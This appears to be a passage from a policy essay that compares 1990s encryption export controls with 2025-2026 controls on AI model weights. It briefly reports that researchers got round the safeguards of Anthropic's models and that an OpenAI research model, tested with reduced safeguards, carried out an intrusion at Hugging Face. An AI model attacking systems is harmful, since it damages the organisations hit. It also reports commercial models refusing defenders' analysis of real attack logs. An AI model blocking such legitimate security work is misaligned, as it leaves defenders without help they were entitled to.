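Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion suggests that a court would look for a firm deadline, prompt review by a judge and clear grounds for refusal in such a system.

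This seems a sensible precaution, because if a court later decided that weights are speech, a licensing system with these features might survive, while one modelled on the encryption rules probably would not. But a firm deadline would sometimes force officials to decide before evaluators had finished testing a model.

Mark and Scher also think courts would probably allow a well-designed approval system. They see administrative law as the bigger obstacle. Congress would have to give an agency the power to run such a system, and the agency's normal procedures could be too slow to keep up with AI.

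### The January 2025 rule

The first American export control on model weights did not apply to open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Exporting them to many countries required a licence. Companies in the United States and certain allied countries could send them to most places without one, but not to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology.

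The Bureau said more capable models could help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. It wanted to keep such models from those actors while giving trusted partners access. These dangers apply at least as much to a model that anyone can download, but the Bureau did not explain in its announcement why it exempted open models.

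The Bureau's second exemption, for any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, hints at the reason. It applied even if the developer had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Whenever someone published a stronger open model, the closed models below it would become exempt. Officials apparently saw little point in controlling weights when better ones were free. In 1996 President Clinton had taken the opposite approach to encryption, keeping the controls whether or not foreigners had comparable products.

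Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, although the Bureau was not enforcing it. The Bureau planned to remove it formally by the end of September 2026.

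### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department took a different approach on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, even an employee in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide.

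Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR also let it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm found both grounds novel and pointed to several weaknesses:

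- The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The letter did not identify what Fable and Mythos were necessary for.
- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology changes hands. That advice was still on its website.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
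- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere.

On 26 June the department sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown reported on 30 June that the requirement still applied to foreigners outside these groups. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, but foreign users regained access to that model on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards.

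Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had meanwhile sued the government, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Fable 5's return resolved most of the company's complaint, so the case may end as Bernstein's did, without a lasting decision on whether the government had the power it used.

The order would have worked poorly against open weights. The EAR provision on military intelligence applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published software generally is not. To control weights that are already public, the department would first have to amend its regulations to add an exception for them, like the existing ones for encryption software and gun files.

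A letter sent just before a release is harder to assess. The weights would still be subject to the EAR at that point, but under the ordinary rule, posting them for everyone would remove them from its scope. The department could try to forbid the posting itself, as it did for encryption by defining an upload to a public server as an export. The *Bernstein* judges objected to the resulting licence system.

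### Open weights in the American review

Since the executive order of 2 June, the US government has relied on a voluntary programme of review before release, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. On 26 June another AI developer said it was offering its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. This kind of staged release does not suit open weights, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model leaked.

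By July the discussion had moved from American models going abroad to Chinese models coming in. According to MacCarthy, some officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes attempts to ban the use of Chinese models in the United States. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions.

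The campaign may have had some effect. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. By contrast, the American order to Anthropic treated the use of a hosted model as an export.

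The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. The exemption may not cover a new model's first release, because the model is not public until then. The ministry would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests it wants to supervise such releases more than stop them. It also said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

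The list was still a draft in early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim system evidently allowed at least one major open release.

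### Publishing, copying and using

A law on open weights could target the developer who publishes them, other people who pass them on, or the people who use them. American export rules currently treat these acts as follows:

| Act | Example | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | OpenAI posts gpt-oss for anyone to download | Takes the weights outside the rules |
| Redistribution | An American website offers copies of Kimi K3 | Outside the rules, because the weights are already public |
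| Use at home | A company in Ohio runs Kimi K3 on its own computers | Not an export |

A government has its best chance to act just before a developer first publishes the weights, when it knows who the developer is and nobody outside the company has a copy. A licence requirement at this stage is also the clearest case of a prior restraint, so the First Amendment objection would be strongest here if weights are speech. The government could not avoid that objection by saying it restricts only exports, because a file on a public website reaches both Americans and foreigners. An American licence requirement also would not stop Moonshot from publishing in China.

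American export law has covered redistribution before. FreeBSD's American developers could not legally send Young's encryption code back out of the country, though it had come from Australia. The law also applied to Karn, who wanted to export code that somebody else had already published. The government could restrict American websites that redistribute weights in the same way. Foreign websites would keep distributing them, as servers in Finland and South Africa did with eBones.

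The United States sometimes also claims authority over goods made abroad. Miller Chevalier gives the example of the German manufacturer Bosch, on which the Bureau imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had used equipment derived from American technology to make sensors and software for Huawei or its affiliates, without the American licences this required. The January 2025 rule took a similar approach to weights, and might have covered some Chinese models if it had not exempted open ones. Such a claim can work against a large company with business in the United States, but it would have little effect on a volunteer who runs a download site in a country that does not cooperate.

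An export control does not apply to an American who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home, just as it did not stop Americans from importing Young's DES library. Adding Moonshot to the Bureau's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, could cut the company off from American technology but would not make it illegal to use its K3 model. To restrict its use, the government would need a different kind of law, such as sanctions or a rule that makes companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

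That kind of law would also raise the question of whether people have a First Amendment right to use AI models. Rozenshtein accepts that they may, even if weights are not speech, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its compiled code is unreadable. He thinks this right seldom protects the distribution of weights, because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. But a ban on Chinese models could stop Americans from using them in any form. Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to send code out of the country, so their cases offer little guidance on whether Americans have a right to use a foreign model.

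## What such controls delay, and whom they harm

American officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The encryption controls did not stop Eric Young from writing a cipher, but they could still have served that purpose if most people abroad did not use one. The main studies from the 1990s suggest that the controls slowed the use of encryption, though nobody measured by how much. The controls also harmed some Americans.

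### Encryption was available but little used

By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Critics cited the count as proof that the export controls had failed. A National Research Council committee, whose members included a retired NSA official and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, examined this argument. It took testimony from officials and companies, and read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products.

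The National Research Council's committee agreed that a determined foreigner could get good encryption. It thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download it, and major governments made their own. But it concluded that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It explained that people mostly use encryption when it comes inside a program they already have. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls limited the encryption they could export. Few foreign companies filled the gap. The Commerce Department and the NSA had looked for general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in and found none.

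This reasoning is plausible, but it does not separate the effect of the controls from a general lack of interest. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally use any kind they liked within the United States. The committee thought both causes probably contributed.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the foreign part of the earlier count by posting a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, offered ciphers that allowed longer keys than DES.

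Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The total also depends on how hard people looked. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the team found five from a single company that had existed since 1996.

The two studies differ somewhat on quality. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. The committee had found serious faults in the foreign brochures, including a British product that accepted single-character keys, but it had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. A list of 805 products is good evidence that foreigners could get encryption, but it gives almost no indication of how many did, because neither study counted users.

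### Why ordinary users went without

Diffie and Landau argue that the controls reduced the use of encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. Their explanation is commercial:

- A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products that it could export.
- Engineers have to design security into a product from the start, and adding it to a finished one for the home market works badly.
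- Selling two versions is expensive, and it tells foreign customers that they are getting the worse one.

They offer no measurement, and they acknowledge that encryption faced other obstacles. It was technically hard to build into communication systems, and buyers benefited little from it until nearly everyone else had it too.

Netscape's browser shows how the controls weakened the encryption Americans used. The company sold a boxed version with strong encryption in the United States and offered another version for download. Foreigners could get the download too, so Netscape limited that version's encryption to what the export rules readily allowed. According to the National Research Council, far more Americans used the download, because it was easier to get. Encryption threatened the FBI's wiretaps, and the bureau told the council's committee that the controls may well have slowed sales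 of encryption products within the United States.

Slower adoption was valuable to an intelligence agency even when the encryption was weak. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and is recorded. If many people do, the recordings soon fill the available storage, even if the agency could break any one of them. On this account, officials had much more to fear from an encryption feature in every email program than from a package like eBones, which a system programmer had to find, compile and install.

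This is the strongest evidence from the 1990s that a control can work without stopping everyone. It is relevant to a government that wants to keep ordinary people from adopting something. It is less relevant to a government worried about a few skilled attackers, because skilled people could already download good encryption.

### Who paid for the delay

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had inhibited the use of Kerberos for authentication, its main purpose, because most sites that distributed it removed all of its encryption. Users therefore lost a kind of security that the government had no wish to restrict.

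The export rules also left American companies with business abroad exposed. In one case reported to the committee, intruders at a multinational company's customer support site in China apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult. The site belonged to a Chinese company, so it did not clearly qualify for the favourable treatment given to American-controlled firms.

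Nobody knows how much the controls cost American software companies. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its low figure, several hundred million dollars a year, covers only products sold purely for security. Its high figure, many tens of billions, covers everything that might usefully include encryption. Individual lost sales are also hard to identify, because a foreign customer may have chosen a local supplier on price.

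Brokat, a German company, is a fairly clear case of export controls harming American companies. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department, who found that Brokat had won half of the European market for internet banking software. It had entered that market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so its American competitors lost sales of much more than encryption.

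Other foreign companies advertised their freedom from American rules. Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors, and Data Fellows in Finland told customers that its products were much more secure than American exports. Some governments also distrusted American exports. In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on. The agency that received the warning replied that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy security software from India.

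### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

An exporter who wanted to avoid a munitions licence could sell mass-market software with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The next January an MIT student did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every possible key takes

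2<sup>40</sup> / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Each extra bit doubles the work. The 56-bit keys used by DES would have kept the same computer busy for about 2,750 years.

The rules also limited the *key exchange*, the step in which a browser and a server agree on a secret key. To qualify for easy export, a program could use public keys of at most 512 bits for this step. Many servers still supported these export-grade exchanges 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, and in 2015 researchers published two attacks that used them.

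In the FREAK attack, someone who could alter network traffic changed a browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent a 512-bit key, and browsers with a particular bug accepted it although they had not requested it. The attacker could break the key in several hours on rented computers for about $100. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many connections.

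Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of key exchange, and exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the choice between full-strength and export-grade encryption, so an attacker could downgrade a connection to export grade. Most of the work of breaking a 512-bit exchange depends only on a large prime number, and most vulnerable servers used the same few primes. After about a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

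FREAK's discoverers reported when they announced it that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. These are counts of servers that an attacker could have used, and the number of actual attacks is unknown.

Kerberos caused neither problem. MIT removed the cipher from Bones without substituting a weak one, and the attacks were on the separate protocol that protects web connections. Young is distantly connected to FREAK because one of the programs with the bug was OpenSSL, which grew out of his SSLeay. It presumably supported export-grade keys to communicate with the weakened American software.

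The damage lasted because networked programs have to work with older programs. An AI model seldom has to be compatible with older models, so a deliberately weakened one is less likely to leave the same kind of fault behind.

### Who waits longest for a withheld model?

There is at least one mathematical analysis of whom a control on AI delays. In it, Commey considers a developer that withholds a model useful for both attack and defence, and compares three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or organised criminals, can steal a substitute, distil one or buy access through an intermediary. Defenders, such as a hospital's security staff, have fewer ways to get one. Opportunists would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

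Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The model assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month, for a group that still lacks it, never changes. If λ is the rate per year, then:

- average wait = 1/λ
- chance of still having no substitute after t years = e<sup>−λt</sup>
- expected capability that immediate release adds, measured at year t = q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. The last formula includes the chance of still being without an equivalent model, because release adds nothing for people who would have had one by then anyway. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, a one-year horizon and q = 1 for every group.

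| | Assumed rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other source | About 0 | No substitute expected | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Restriction therefore favours adversaries over defenders in this example, because adversaries find substitutes faster. The difference is small and depends on q. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), and release adds about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

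Commey assumed these rates rather than estimating them from data. Other rates can reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

The model also doesn't imply that release is better, even with the original rates. Opportunists gain the most from release, and a government may reasonably care more about them than about the gap between the other two groups. Release also cannot be undone. Commey assigns values to these harms and to the benefits of wider access, and compares four policies. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model about 1.7 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then release with minimal restrictions.

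Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when the assumptions varied over a narrower range and rose to 32% over a wider one. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

A head start helps only if defenders use it in time. Suppose that selected defenders put protections in place at rate μ and have the model to themselves for τ years. The chance that they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before public release is

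μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A three-month head start then succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly improves the odds. The value of a delay therefore depends at least as much on how quickly defenders work as on how long it lasts.

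For open-weight models, the weakest assumption is that the groups find substitutes independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, about five months after Anthropic described Mythos Preview, everyone with enough hardware, including opportunists, could get a model that built complete exploits. Commey acknowledges omitting shared events of this kind. If such events are common, a restriction delays all three groups by a similar number of months, and opportunists do not go a whole year without a source. Adversaries would keep an advantage only through private routes such as theft.

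Some evidence suggests that restrictions can hinder defenders. Commey describes an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI investigated and attributed it mainly to one of its own research models, which was being tested with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on hosted services caused this problem, not an export control, and one case cannot show how often it happens. But an American ban on the use of Chinese models would have removed the alternative.

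### What followed the order of June 2026

The American order against Anthropic is the only real test so far of an export control on an AI model in use, and it applied to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Anthropic cut off access for Americans as well as foreigners, much as Netscape had given everyone who downloaded its browser the export version.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order pushed customers towards other suppliers. They point to GLM-5.2 and Rio de Janeiro's model, both released within two days of the order, and to Sakana, a Japanese AI company that advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

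Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three were responses to American policy. Z.ai and Rio must have started on their models before the order. They may have brought their announcements forward or reworded them, but Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence from either about the timing. Sakana's slogan is better evidence because it mentions export controls. It shows that the company expected the subject to attract customers, as Cybernetica and Data Fellows had in the 1990s, but not that any customers switched.

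National projects based on Chinese models also began before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates, released in 2025. According to Sharma, governments choose such models because they are cheap and seem to offer more control than a foreign service. The short-lived rule of January 2025, which also limited many countries' access to computing power, had already given them a reason to doubt whether the United States was reliable.

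Gomes predicted in April 2026, two months before the order, that restrictions would send users to suppliers outside Western regulation. His evidence came from other kinds of restriction. Smugglers had moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that their employees used forbidden public AI tools. These findings suggest that people get round restrictions when they want something badly enough, but they don't show what happens when a government withdraws one model and similar ones remain on sale.

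The usage data cannot show what effect the order had. Graylin and Rosenwasser trace the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter from late 2024, but their article appeared on 1 July 2026, so almost all of the growth it describes must have come before the order or within days of it. Their 2026 share covers only the top models, so it may not be comparable with the earlier one.

Dunivin's count of scientific papers has a similar limit, because it ends in June 2026 and researchers choose their models months before they publish. It does show a strong earlier trend toward open-weight models. Among papers that relied on one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen rose to 22.0%. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight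 use since 2023. After adjustment for other differences, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. American unreliability explains this trend poorly, because the trend is much stronger inside China, where the leading American services were not officially available in the first place.

To detect an effect of the order, a researcher would need to compare customers who lost access to Fable with similar customers who had never used it, before and after 12 June. The launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July would complicate even that comparison. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after K3's release, but customers had an obvious reason to buy a new model close to the American frontier, regardless of the order.
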